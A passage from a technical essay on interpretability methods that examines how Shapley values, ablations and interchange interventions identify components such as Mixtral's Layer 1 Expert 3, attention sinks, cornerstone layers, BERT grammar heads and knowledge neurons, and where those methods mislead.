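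The objection is weaker against the tests of A in P, Q and R, because there the researcher swaps the component's entire output without training a transformation. It becomes serious when someone trains a powerful transformation on a high-scoring layer and reports that the layer carries the expected variable.

### Several explanations for one network

Even without learned transformations, one network can pass the tests for several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is the same task as multiplying x1 and x2, with 0 and 1 in place of +1 and −1.

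They first searched the network for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each one by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could carry their variables. Both algorithms had alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, 159 in total. In similar networks trained to compute a single logic gate, widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations but usually left more than one.

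Some of these explanations may be compatible in a weaker sense. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with a backup copy does compute the same thing twice. Two different algorithms that both pass every swap are a more serious problem for the claim that a component performs step X, because in a rival explanation the same component may perform another step or none. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

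These networks are far smaller than language models, and the authors acknowledge that larger networks may behave differently. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

In language models, the reported circuit can also depend on the data and the search settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the effect of replacing the signal on each connection in GPT-2 small with its value on an altered prompt varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Circuit-finding methods average estimates of these effects and then apply a cut-off, so resampling the prompts or changing a setting often produced a very different circuit. The researchers recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

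### Equal accuracy, different circuits

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how many components are needed to carry a variable in networks that perform equally well. The team applied interchange interventions to sets of components and recorded how often the network then gave the answer implied by the donor input. A set counted as large enough if this happened in more than 90% of cases. For the name-completion task, the base and donor inputs differed in which name was repeated, and the team swapped the outputs of the chosen attention heads at the last token.

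| Networks | Task | Accuracy | Smallest set that carries the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 small recurrent networks | Whether a sequence of bits so far has an odd number of 1s | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture | Name completion | 98.9% to 99.8% | 3 heads in GPT-2 small, 2 in each of the others |
| Ten training runs of Pythia-160m | Name completion | 91% to 99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three; the smallest set found in the last run has 5 |
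| Three instruction-tuned models from one family | Recall of capital cities | At least 99.9% | 3 heads with 0.5 billion parameters, 2 with 1.5 billion, 3 with 3 billion |

The ten Pythia runs differed only in their random seed. In one, swapping a single head produced the donor's answer on 99.4% of prompts, while in another, swapping the best single head did so on only 23.6%. The circuit can also change during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy on name completion stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A researcher who described this head's role at the peak could not assume the description still held at the end of training, even though v for the intact network had hardly changed.

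Claims about the size of a circuit also need more data than researchers often collect. A simulation by He and colleagues tested the common practice of estimating success rates on a sample of prompts and using the estimates to determine the circuit's size. With 100 prompts, this method accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point, and with 2,000 prompts it still accepted 16%. To control the error rate, they used a test that keeps sampling swaps until the evidence is strong enough. The number of swaps it needs grows with the inverse square of the distance between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so halving the distance makes the test about four times as long.

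One successful set is enough to show that three heads can suffice, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every individual head and every pair. Testing the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 swaps in each of the instruction-tuned models.

The three heads in GPT-2 small are consistent with the 26 that Wang and colleagues describe, because swapping outputs at the last token can transfer the result of earlier steps without repeating them. The heads that find the repeated name act at an earlier token, and the model depends on their result for both the base and donor inputs. The smallest set shows where a researcher can switch the answer, but describing the steps that lead to the answer requires further swaps at earlier positions.

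## A high-scoring expert in Mixtral and the first layers of Llama 3

One of Mixtral's 256 experts seems to act like network Q's component A, which only supplies a constant. In June 2025, Dixit and colleagues found that this expert had a dominant Shapley value on every kind of task they tried. Researchers with a different purpose then came across an expert with the same index and traced what it does.

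### One expert in 256

Dixit and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral nine tasks: adding, subtracting and multiplying large whole numbers, recognising sentences in each of five languages, and naming capital cities. To save time, they compressed the model to four bits per weight. It still scored about 90% on addition and subtraction, 55% on multiplication and 70% on capitals. Its only mistakes on the language tasks were identifying four Spanish sentences as Latin. It averaged 87.8% over the nine tasks.

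The early layers scored high on every task, but the later layers' scores depended on the task. The middle layers contributed a lot to arithmetic but very little to naming capitals. In layers 0 to 5, experts that scored high on one task tended to score high on all of them. In layers 6 to 31, experts' scores still agreed closely between similar tasks, such as addition and subtraction, but much less between arithmetic and language.

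Layer 1 had by far the highest average, and nearly all of it came from Expert 3. Removing this expert lowered the average accuracy by 16%, to about 72% if the drop is in percentage points or 74% if it is relative. Removing the other seven experts in the layer made no significant difference.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that the early layers handle processing that most tasks share, and that many experts are redundant. They tested for redundancy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, on which Mixtral scored about 65%. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered the score by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Without the top 40 experts, the model solved none of the problems.

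Expert 3's scores do not show what it does. They would fit equally well whether it interprets every word for the later layers or supplies a constant. The paper's caveat, that the method shows what each unit does but not how, is therefore too weak for this expert.

### The same index in a second study

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines which experts a developer can safely compress or remove. It reports the largest number in each expert's output while the model processed ordinary web text. In the instruction-tuned Mixtral, one expert reached 5,600, and the next highest reached 302.

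A super expert is an expert whose peak output is in the top 0.5%, is more than a tenth of the model's highest, and occurs in a layer where unusually large values enter the residual stream. Mixtral has only one, Layer 1 Expert 3. It is the same expert in the base and instruction-tuned models, and it stays the same when the input is Chinese text, mathematics or code.

The index suggests that this is the expert Dixit and colleagues found, provided both teams count the same way. Dixit and colleagues state that their indices start from zero. Su and colleagues list an Expert 0 in another model and number the layers of several models from 0. So in both papers, Layer 1 Expert 3 is the fourth expert in Mixtral's second layer. If each team had picked one of the 256 experts at random, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 256.

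The effects of removing the expert also agree. Su and colleagues tested the base model on nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, and compared removing the super expert with removing randomly chosen experts.

| Expert removed from Mixtral | Average accuracy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| Layer 1 Expert 3 | 49.4% | 24.3% |
| A random expert from layer 1 | 67.7% | 57.8% |
| A random expert from any layer | 67.8% | 58.2% |

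An ordinary expert in layer 1 is worth about 0.2 percentage points, while Expert 3 is worth 18.5. Expert 3 is therefore probably important because it does something that the other seven experts in the layer do not.

### From a large number to an attention sink

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already described the unusually large values. Each token's vector in Mixtral has 4,096 entries, with a typical size of about 0.3, but a few entries reach about 7,000. Sun and colleagues call an entry a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Mixtral, massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 positions, and only at certain tokens: the first token of the text, punctuation marks, and words such as "and" and "of".

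Su and colleagues combine these findings with their own to explain how a super expert affects the rest of the model:

1. The router gives the super expert an exceptionally high score for the first token. For other tokens, it spreads its scores more evenly over the experts.
2. A few unusually large weights in the expert's last matrix produce an output with enormous entries.
3. The layer adds this output to the residual stream, which carries the enormous entries to nearly all later layers.
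4. Before each attention layer, the model normalises every token's vector. The enormous entries dominate the result, so the first token's vector is almost the same whatever the word is.
5. Attention heads compare later tokens with the first token, find a better match there than elsewhere, and direct most of their attention to it. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

The normalisation in step 4 divides each entry by the root mean square of the whole vector, then multiplies it by a learned weight:

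normalised x_i = g_i × x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

If one of the 4,096 entries is 6,400 and all the others are about 0.3, the root mean square is about 6,400/√4,096 = 100. Dividing by 100 turns the large entry into 64 and the others into about 0.003, before the learned weights are applied. Without the large entry, the others would each have been about 1. The information about the word is almost gone. The exact size of the massive activation is also lost, because an entry of 7,000 would become 64 too.

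In step 5, a head turns its match scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The weights add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful. Sun and colleagues found that the scores for ordinary tokens were often negative, while those for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive.

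For example, suppose that 20 ordinary tokens have a score of −5 and the sink has a score of 1. The sink receives 95% of the attention. If its score also fell to −5, each of the 21 tokens would receive 4.8%, and every ordinary token would have about 20 times as much influence on the head's output as before.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model with 6,144 experts, Su and colleagues removed the three super experts that are the source of the sink. The massive activations disappeared, and attention to the first token fell by roughly 90% across layers. The model's GSM8K score fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. With reasoning mode on, its score on a harder set of mathematics problems fell from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

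Su and colleagues did not measure the sinks in Mixtral after removing Expert 3, so the last part of the explanation is an extrapolation from Qwen. The extrapolation is plausible because Mixtral has massive activations and no other expert in its early layers produces comparable ones.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Massive activations could carry important information about the text. To test this, Sun and colleagues took two Llama 2 models and, at the layer where the massive activations first appear, either set them to zero or fixed them at their averages over 100 texts. They then let the rest of the computation run as usual. In the smaller model, this meant changing at most four numbers. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better, and guessing on the five benchmarks would give an accuracy of about 40%.

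| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 5.47 | 71.94% | 4.88 |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | Infinite | 37.50% | 5,729 |
| Set to their mean | 68.94% | 5.47 | 71.92% | 4.88 |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero caused no drop in performance.

The largest massive activation in the 7B model averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any in training and removes the feature that attracts attention to the token. Setting it to its mean changes it by only a few percent, and normalisation removes most of that change. The model therefore depends on the value being large, but hardly on how it varies from text to text. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work like constant bias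 terms in an ordinary neural network, which makes them enabling conditions for tasks such as arithmetic.

The same distinction helps with a dispute about image models. Some vision transformers have extra tokens called registers, which their designers thought collected information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's output in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. In the four models they tested, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the registers had been passing on important information about each image, accuracy should have fallen much more.

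These results suggest that Expert 3's Shapley value depends heavily on the baseline. Dixit and colleagues ablated an expert by leaving out its contribution, which removes the constant. A baseline that kept the constant could reduce the score to almost nothing, but a simple average over all tokens would not keep it. Expert 3's output is very large at a few tokens and modest at the rest, so the average would add a weaker version of the constant at every token. The researcher would need a separate average for the tokens that serve as sinks.

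Expert 3 is also a little less passive than component A in network Q, because it produces massive activations at only some tokens. The early layers therefore have to select those tokens. Fixing the activations at their mean values leaves them at the same tokens, so it doesn't test this selection.

### Cornerstone layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) had found a similar concentration of importance before either study of Mixtral's experts. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, they estimated Shapley values for whole layers in three models, using accuracy on six benchmarks of reading, science and common sense as the metric. They treated each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component, and grouped all the experts in a Mixtral layer into one component. The early layers dominated in each model, and they called the top three "cornerstone layers".

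| Model | Cornerstone layers | Share of total Shapley value | Average drop when one is removed | Average drop when another layer is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral | Attention 0, experts of layer 0, experts of layer 1 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing a single cornerstone layer often reduced the Llama models' accuracy to chance. Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six benchmarks. One of Mixtral's cornerstones is layer 1, which contains Expert 3, although one sentence in the paper gives layer 3 instead.

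Zhang and colleagues offer two hypotheses, which they do not regard as definitive conclusions. The cornerstone layers may process the initial word vectors into a form that all later layers depend on. The other layers may work together and have overlapping functions, so that removing one does little harm.

The first hypothesis infers the layers' role from their score. The layers come early and the model collapses without them, which fits the hypothesis, but the same would be true of a layer that writes a massive activation into the residual stream. In the Llama 2 experiment, setting a handful of massive activations to zero reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

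The Shapley values are also incomplete. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues removed at most four layers at a time, and only adjacent ones. Llama 3 8B has 64 attention and MLP layers, and the full Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible number of other layers present. Comparisons with at most four layers missing account for only 4/64, or about 6%, of that weight.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates the values, because it leaves out heavily damaged networks in which no layer makes much difference, but they argue that the ranking remains accurate. However, the method would miss overlapping functions in distant layers, which their second hypothesis allows. A layer with a backup ten layers away would score close to zero, because the method never removes both. The result for the cornerstone layers is more reliable, since removing any one of them does so much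 damage.

### One layer, one token

In a later experiment, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*) removed the output of MLP 0, one of the cornerstone layers in Llama 3 8B, at the first token only. They did not modify attention layer 0.

A head counted as having a sink if tokens gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers had one. After the ablation, no head had one at any depth. The length of the first token's vector stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to more than 100 times their length.

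The ablation also changed how the tokens' vectors differ from one another. When one vector is far longer than the rest, nearly all the variation lies along a single direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure this with a form of entropy that is low when a few directions dominate. This entropy normally fell to 0.02 bits in the middle layers, but stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits after the ablation. They propose that sinks stop the middle layers from mixing information between tokens too much.

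This experiment shows that MLP 0 creates the sink in Llama 3 8B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured attention and vector lengths, not task accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that the sink causes the layer's high Shapley value. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy but removed the layer at every token, so the drop they observed could come from losing the constant at the first token, the processing of all the other tokens, or both.

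A researcher could separate these two explanations by measuring accuracy twice, once with the output of MLP 0 removed only at the first token and once with it removed at every other token. A large drop from removing it at the first token would suggest that the layer matters for the same reason as Expert 3, while a large drop from removing it at the other tokens would support the hypothesis about processing word vectors. Neither result would explain why attention layer 0 is also a cornerstone.

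By contrast, Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing one stage only partly reduces the effect on entropy. In some models, the sinks survive even when the ablation prevents one direction from dominating. A single layer's score would then reflect only part of the process that produces the constant.

### Is making a sink a mechanism?

One could object that producing an attention sink is itself a mechanism, so the high score did identify a component that implements one. On this view, Expert 3 would write a large, nearly constant vector at certain tokens, and later heads would attend to those tokens when they have little to retrieve. This description includes an operation, its inputs and its effect on other components. If the aim is to explain how heads avoid mixing in irrelevant tokens, Expert 3 is one of the main parts of the mechanism.

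The objection is right about that, but the evidence for this claim comes from router scores, output sizes and experiments on massive activations. The Shapley values only showed that Expert 3 was worth investigating. The claim also doesn't explain Mixtral's arithmetic. To add two seven-digit numbers, the model has to combine the digits and handle carrying, and the constant from Expert 3 does neither.

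Researchers still disagree about what heads gain from a sink. A sink token's value vector is usually small, so a common view is that attending to it lets a head do almost nothing. Sun and colleagues think the head also receives a useful constant. They found that in Llama 2 7B, the sink tokens added nearly the same vector to a layer's attention output at every later token, and that this vector was very similar across texts.

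Sun and colleagues then trained small GPT-2 models with changes to attention. One version gave each head an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. It reached the same perplexity as the standard model without developing massive activations. Massive activations did appear in a version with the extra key and value fixed at zero, which let a head attend to no token and receive nothing, and in a version that added a learned constant to the attention output.

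In these small models, the heads therefore seem to need both a place to send attention and a constant to receive from it. OpenAI's open GPT OSS models provide some further support. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that GPT OSS models still develop massive activations, although the heads in these models have a learned option to attend to nothing, which gives them no constant.

Su and colleagues suggest that super experts also regulate when a text ends. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, on a small Llama model without experts. The features most closely tied to the model's outlier weights were strongly active at the end-of-text marker, which could explain why models repeat themselves without these weights. However, this marker often separates texts in training data, so it is also a natural place for a sink. To support the claim that the features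 regulate when a text ends, a researcher would have to change them without disturbing the sink and check whether the model stops at a different point.

### Newer accounts of the constant

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that massive activations are simply biases. It traces their origin in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where the normalisation step before the MLP amplifies the first token much more than the others, and the MLP then amplifies it further. A Shapley calculation that included only heads and MLPs as components would attribute this joint effect to the MLP.

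Shi and colleagues agree that the first token's vector stays nearly the same across inputs and later layers, but they argue that this makes attention less responsive to the text. They masked some of the vector's dominant entries before attention, which weakened the sinks without removing them. Without further training, this raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model did not learn the best constant, even though removing massive activations altogether can ruin a model.

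Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a function that does not involve attention. A common type of neuron switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If the neuron has weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to its switching point is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

A very large entry in x usually increases this distance, so small changes to the input are less likely to switch the neuron on or off. Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in image classifiers that have no attention layers, so creating sinks cannot be the only reason networks develop these activations.

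Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations to zero in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, and the share of predictions that stayed the same when an attacker made small changes to the input fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Setting four random activations to zero had little effect on either figure.

The drop in accuracy does not favour one account over another, since a network could fail in this way after losing a bias, a sink or a source of stability. The drop in stability is more specific. The stability account is still compatible with the finding that massive activations hardly vary, because a constant value could provide stability too, but it gives the constant a different purpose. The GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value could help test this account, because it has no massive activations but performs as well as the standard model.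 If it were much easier to disrupt with small changes to its input, that would be evidence that massive activations do more than serve attention.

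## Filters, attention heads and neurons labelled by their scores

Researchers learned what Mixtral's Expert 3 does by tracing the effects of its output. In other work, researchers have described the function of image filters, attention heads and single neurons soon after scoring them.

### What excites a filter

Ghorbani and Zou studied an Inception-v3 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It classified 74% of their test images correctly. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered its accuracy to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change its accuracy.

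Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean, so the loss of its average output can't explain this damage. The scores also mostly describe a nearly intact network, because Inception-v3 stops working once about 10% of its filters are missing. Almost all the contributions that affect the scores therefore come from coalitions with more than 90% of the filters in place.

Ghorbani and Zou interpreted the highest-scoring filter in each of seven layers. For each filter, they looked at the five images that gave it the most positive activation and the five that gave it the most negative. They also used Deep Dream, which adjusts an image step by step until it strongly activates the filter. They then labelled each filter with what the images seemed to have in common, such as "white vs. black" and "vertical stripes vs. smooth" for early filters, and "colorfulness" and "crowdedness"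 for later ones.

The Shapley value played no part in choosing these labels, and the images can also be misleading. A filter that responds to crowded pictures might be detecting fine texture, which crowded pictures tend to have. Ten images out of 25,000 are also extreme cases, and the filter may contribute mostly at ordinary levels of activation.

To test the label, a researcher could vary the number of objects in a picture while keeping its texture and colours as similar as possible. If the filter's activation followed the number of objects, the researcher could then try an interchange intervention, replacing the filter's activation on a sparse picture with its activation on a crowded one. If the label is right, the prediction should move towards categories that usually appear in crowds. Ghorbani and Zou report no such test, so "crowdedness" remains a reasonable hypothesis. They recommend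 using the scores alongside other tools.

They also scored filters for single categories, where the metric was the share of that category's images that the network recognised. One of the leading filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one leading filter responds to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because people often appear with dumbbells in photographs. Naming the second filter after the category it scored high on would mislabel it as a dumbbell detector.

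Removing the top 40 filters for a category sharply reduced recognition of that category but left the network's overall performance intact. This is limited evidence of specialisation, because Ghorbani and Zou had already excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, and losing one category out of 1,000 completely lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. The diagonal-stripe filter might also help the network recognise several other striped things.

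Ranking filters by Shapley value identified important ones more efficiently than ranking them by neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients. Removing the top ten filters by Shapley value lowered accuracy on carousels to 20%, while removing the top ten by conductance lowered it to 64%.

### Vulnerable filters

An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. Ghorbani and Zou attacked Inception-v3 with images altered to make it choose a particular wrong category. They scored each filter by its contribution to a single quantity, the attack's success rate minus the network's accuracy on clean images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%.

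The original attack depended on those 16 filters, but the network's vulnerability was not confined to them. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the edited network is still vulnerable to a new attack designed for it.

Suppose an attacker can change an image by one unit in total. Using it on filter A shifts the network's answer by 3, and using it on filter B shifts the answer by 2. The network makes a mistake if the shift exceeds 1.5. The strongest attack on the intact network uses only A, so if the attack stays fixed, A has a Shapley value of 1 and B has 0. Without A, however, the attacker can still cause a mistake by switching to B. If the researcher instead designed the best attack for each coalition of filters, A and B would score 1/2 each.

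A score computed with a fixed attack therefore shows which filters that attack exploits. To find a weakness that attackers could not work around, a researcher would have to let the attack adapt after each ablation. Removing the 16 filters also made attacks designed for other networks 37% less successful on average, so the filters matter to more than one attack. This makes their removal a possible quick repair against attackers who can't inspect the edited network, which is how Ghorbani and Zou present it.

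Another repair did not require knowing what the filters compute. In a smaller network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative contributions to accuracy on a test set balanced across four groups. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% for Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on average. They had computed the contributions on half of the images and measured the improvement on the other half, so the result is direct evidence that the repair works. It does not show whether the removed filters responded to skin colour, lighting, hair or something else.

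### Attention heads and grammar

*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) looks for the attention heads that handle English grammar in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 144 heads each. It uses BLiMP, a dataset of 67 grammatical constructions with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has a correct sentence, such as "Aaron broke the unicycle", and an incorrect one, such as "Aaron broken the unicycle".

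They trained a classifier, along with small adapters that adjust the language model, to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair with the same construction. The training data included 800 pairs from every construction. They then used another 100 pairs per construction to estimate each head's Shapley value, with the classifier's accuracy as the metric. This gave a list of 144 scores for each of the 67 constructions, and they grouped similar lists into ten clusters.

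The clusters often made linguistic sense, and six of the ten had a close counterpart in the other model. Fekete and Bjerva conclude that certain heads are "systematically responsible for processing distinct linguistic phenomena". To test the clusters in BERT, they switched off the ten heads with the highest scores for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. If constructions in a cluster share processing, accuracy should fall more inside the cluster than outside it.

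| BERT cluster | What it mainly concerns | Significantly more damage inside the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity | Words such as "ever", which need a setting such as a negation or a question | Yes |
| Binding | Which noun "himself" or "herself" can refer to | Yes |
| Filler-gap | Phrases that appear away from their usual place, as in many questions | Yes |
| Island effects | Limits on moving a phrase out of part of a sentence | No |
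| Quantifiers | Expressions such as "at most" and "fewer than" | No |
| "Wh" versus "that" | The choice between words such as "who" and "that" before a clause | No |

The quantifier and "wh" clusters had only four data points each for damage inside the cluster, too few for a useful test. The island cluster had more data, and damage was, if anything, slightly smaller inside it than outside. Fekete and Bjerva compared these results with 125 random clusters and found significant differences in only two, so the three positive results are unlikely to be due to chance.

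The test is partly circular, however. Constructions in the same cluster have similar head scores, so their top ten heads tend to overlap. Switching off the top heads for one construction therefore switches off many of the top heads for its neighbours. Greater damage inside the cluster confirms that the scores predict which heads the classifier needs, but the same damage would occur if the shared heads supplied something other than grammatical knowledge.

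The results for agreement are less clear. All eight constructions that test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these" fell into one BERT cluster, but that cluster held 25 constructions from nine grammatical categories. The cluster had no close counterpart in RoBERTa, so it was not among the six in the pruning comparison. In RoBERTa, the same eight constructions shared a smaller cluster with three kinds of subject-verb agreement and one construction about transitive verbs.

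Fekete and Bjerva suggest that RoBERTa separates the constructions better because its training text was ten times as large. Comparing the two models can't establish this because they also differ in other ways. The clustering was less stable in BERT. Across 100 repeated runs, the match with the published BERT clusters averaged 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match and random clusters scored 0.28. The average for RoBERTa was 0.77.

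The scores also warrant caution for two reasons. Fekete and Bjerva used zero ablation, and they acknowledge that the disruption it causes is hard to separate from a head's real importance. Their sampling procedure could also stop once the sign of a head's score was reasonably clear, although the clusters depend on the scores' size as well.

### Computing agreement, or only being needed for it

A head could score high on agreement without computing agreement. It might instead help the classifier tell the first sentence from the second, or bring information to the place where the classifier reads it. Interchange interventions could distinguish these possibilities.

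A simpler classifier judges one sentence at a time. A sentence such as "The student performs" is grammatical if its subject and verb are both singular or both plural. If we code singular as +1 and plural as −1, the right answer is the product of the two inputs, which is the same task that networks P, Q and R solved. The table gives the predicted judgement for the base sentence "The student performs" when one head's output comes from a donor sentence.

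| What the head carries | Donor: "The student perform" | Donor: "The students perform" |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's number | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
| The verb's number | Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical |
| Whether the two agree | Ungrammatical | Grammatical |
| None of these | Grammatical | Grammatical |

A head in the last row could have a high Shapley value, since ablating it might disable the classifier. But a head with a working backup could give the same two results, so the researcher would also have to swap groups of heads. A head in the third row might also carry the judgement without computing it. To rule this out, the researcher would have to check that the subject's number and the verb's number reach the head separately, and that changing either one alters the head's output as predicted.

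Another test would leave out the classifier. BERT's original training included filling in hidden words, so a researcher could hide the verb and compare the probabilities of "performs" and "perform". If ablating a head ruins the classifier's accuracy but leaves the verbs' relative probabilities unchanged, the head probably matters for the classifier rather than for BERT's own prediction of the verb. A control task in the same format, such as picking the sentence that mentions an animal, would identify heads that matter for comparing any two sentences.

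Fekete and Bjerva did not test what the heads compute. They preferred Shapley values to causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the effect of a change to the text passes through a particular component, arguing that the method's word-level edits are hard to apply to constructions such as islands. That is a fair reason for a study of 67 constructions, but it doesn't apply to agreement, where changing one word is enough.

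### Neurons for facts

The debate about single neurons has gone further, because several teams have tested the proposed function. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, asked BERT to fill in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and looked for the MLP neurons that express the fact. They scored the neurons with a form of integrated gradients. Let a be a neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and let P(x) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to x. The score adds up the effect of raising the activation gradually from zero to a:

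score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0)

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The exact score is therefore how much the answer's probability falls when a researcher sets that one neuron to zero and lets the others change in response. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

As its formula is written, the knowledge-neuron score raises one neuron's activation while the others stay at their normal values, whereas ordinary integrated gradients raises all the inputs from the baseline together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) equates ordinary integrated gradients with the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities. Suppose the answer's probability is x + y − xy, where x and y are the activations of two neurons that back each other up, and both are normally 1. Raising them together from 0 gives each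 a score of 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. Raising one while the other stays at 1 gives each a score of 0, so the knowledge-neuron score misses backups in the same way that single lesions do.

Dai and colleagues worked with 27,738 facts, each phrased in several ways. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons whose scores were above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by most phrasings of the fact, to filter out those that responded to wording or grammar. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required degree of sharing until the average was between two and five.

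They then changed the neurons and compared the effects with those of other neurons.

| Intervention | Neurons chosen by score | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | Answer's probability falls by 29.0% | Falls by 1.5% (neurons chosen for high activation) |
| Double the activations | Answer's probability rises by 31.2% | Falls by 1.3% (neurons chosen for high activation) |
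| Edit output weights to give a new answer | New answer comes first in 34.4% of cases | 0% (random neurons) |

They also checked what activates the neurons. Average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, but 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the first. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences that called Dublin the capital and weakly to one that called it an iconic destination. These are tests of the neurons' functional role, and they provide much more evidence about it than the scores alone.

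The editing result is harder to interpret. To make BERT give a new answer, Dai and colleagues subtracted the vector for the old answer from each neuron's output weights and added eight times the vector for the new one. Any neuron that is active on the prompt would push the model towards the new word, whether or not it had stored the old fact. Random neurons are a weak comparison because many may be nearly inactive on the prompt. Neurons with similar activation but low scores would have been a better comparison.

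### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same scoring method to grammar instead of facts about the world, using BLiMP sentences in which BERT has to choose between a singular determiner ("this" or "that") and a plural one ("these" or "those"). The method picked out one neuron for the singular determiners and another for the plural ones. The plural neuron was among those selected for every noun that appeared with "these" or "those".

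Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of plural expressions that had not been used to find the neuron, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which appears more often with plurals but can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar.

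Suppressing the neurons had little effect on BERT's choices, reversing at most 5.2% of its preferences on the four sets of sentences that Niu and colleagues report. For facts, they cite other researchers' tests, in which edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model.

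They found similar limits in ROME, a related method that edits a fact by changing the weights of an MLP layer. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still called Rome the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain.

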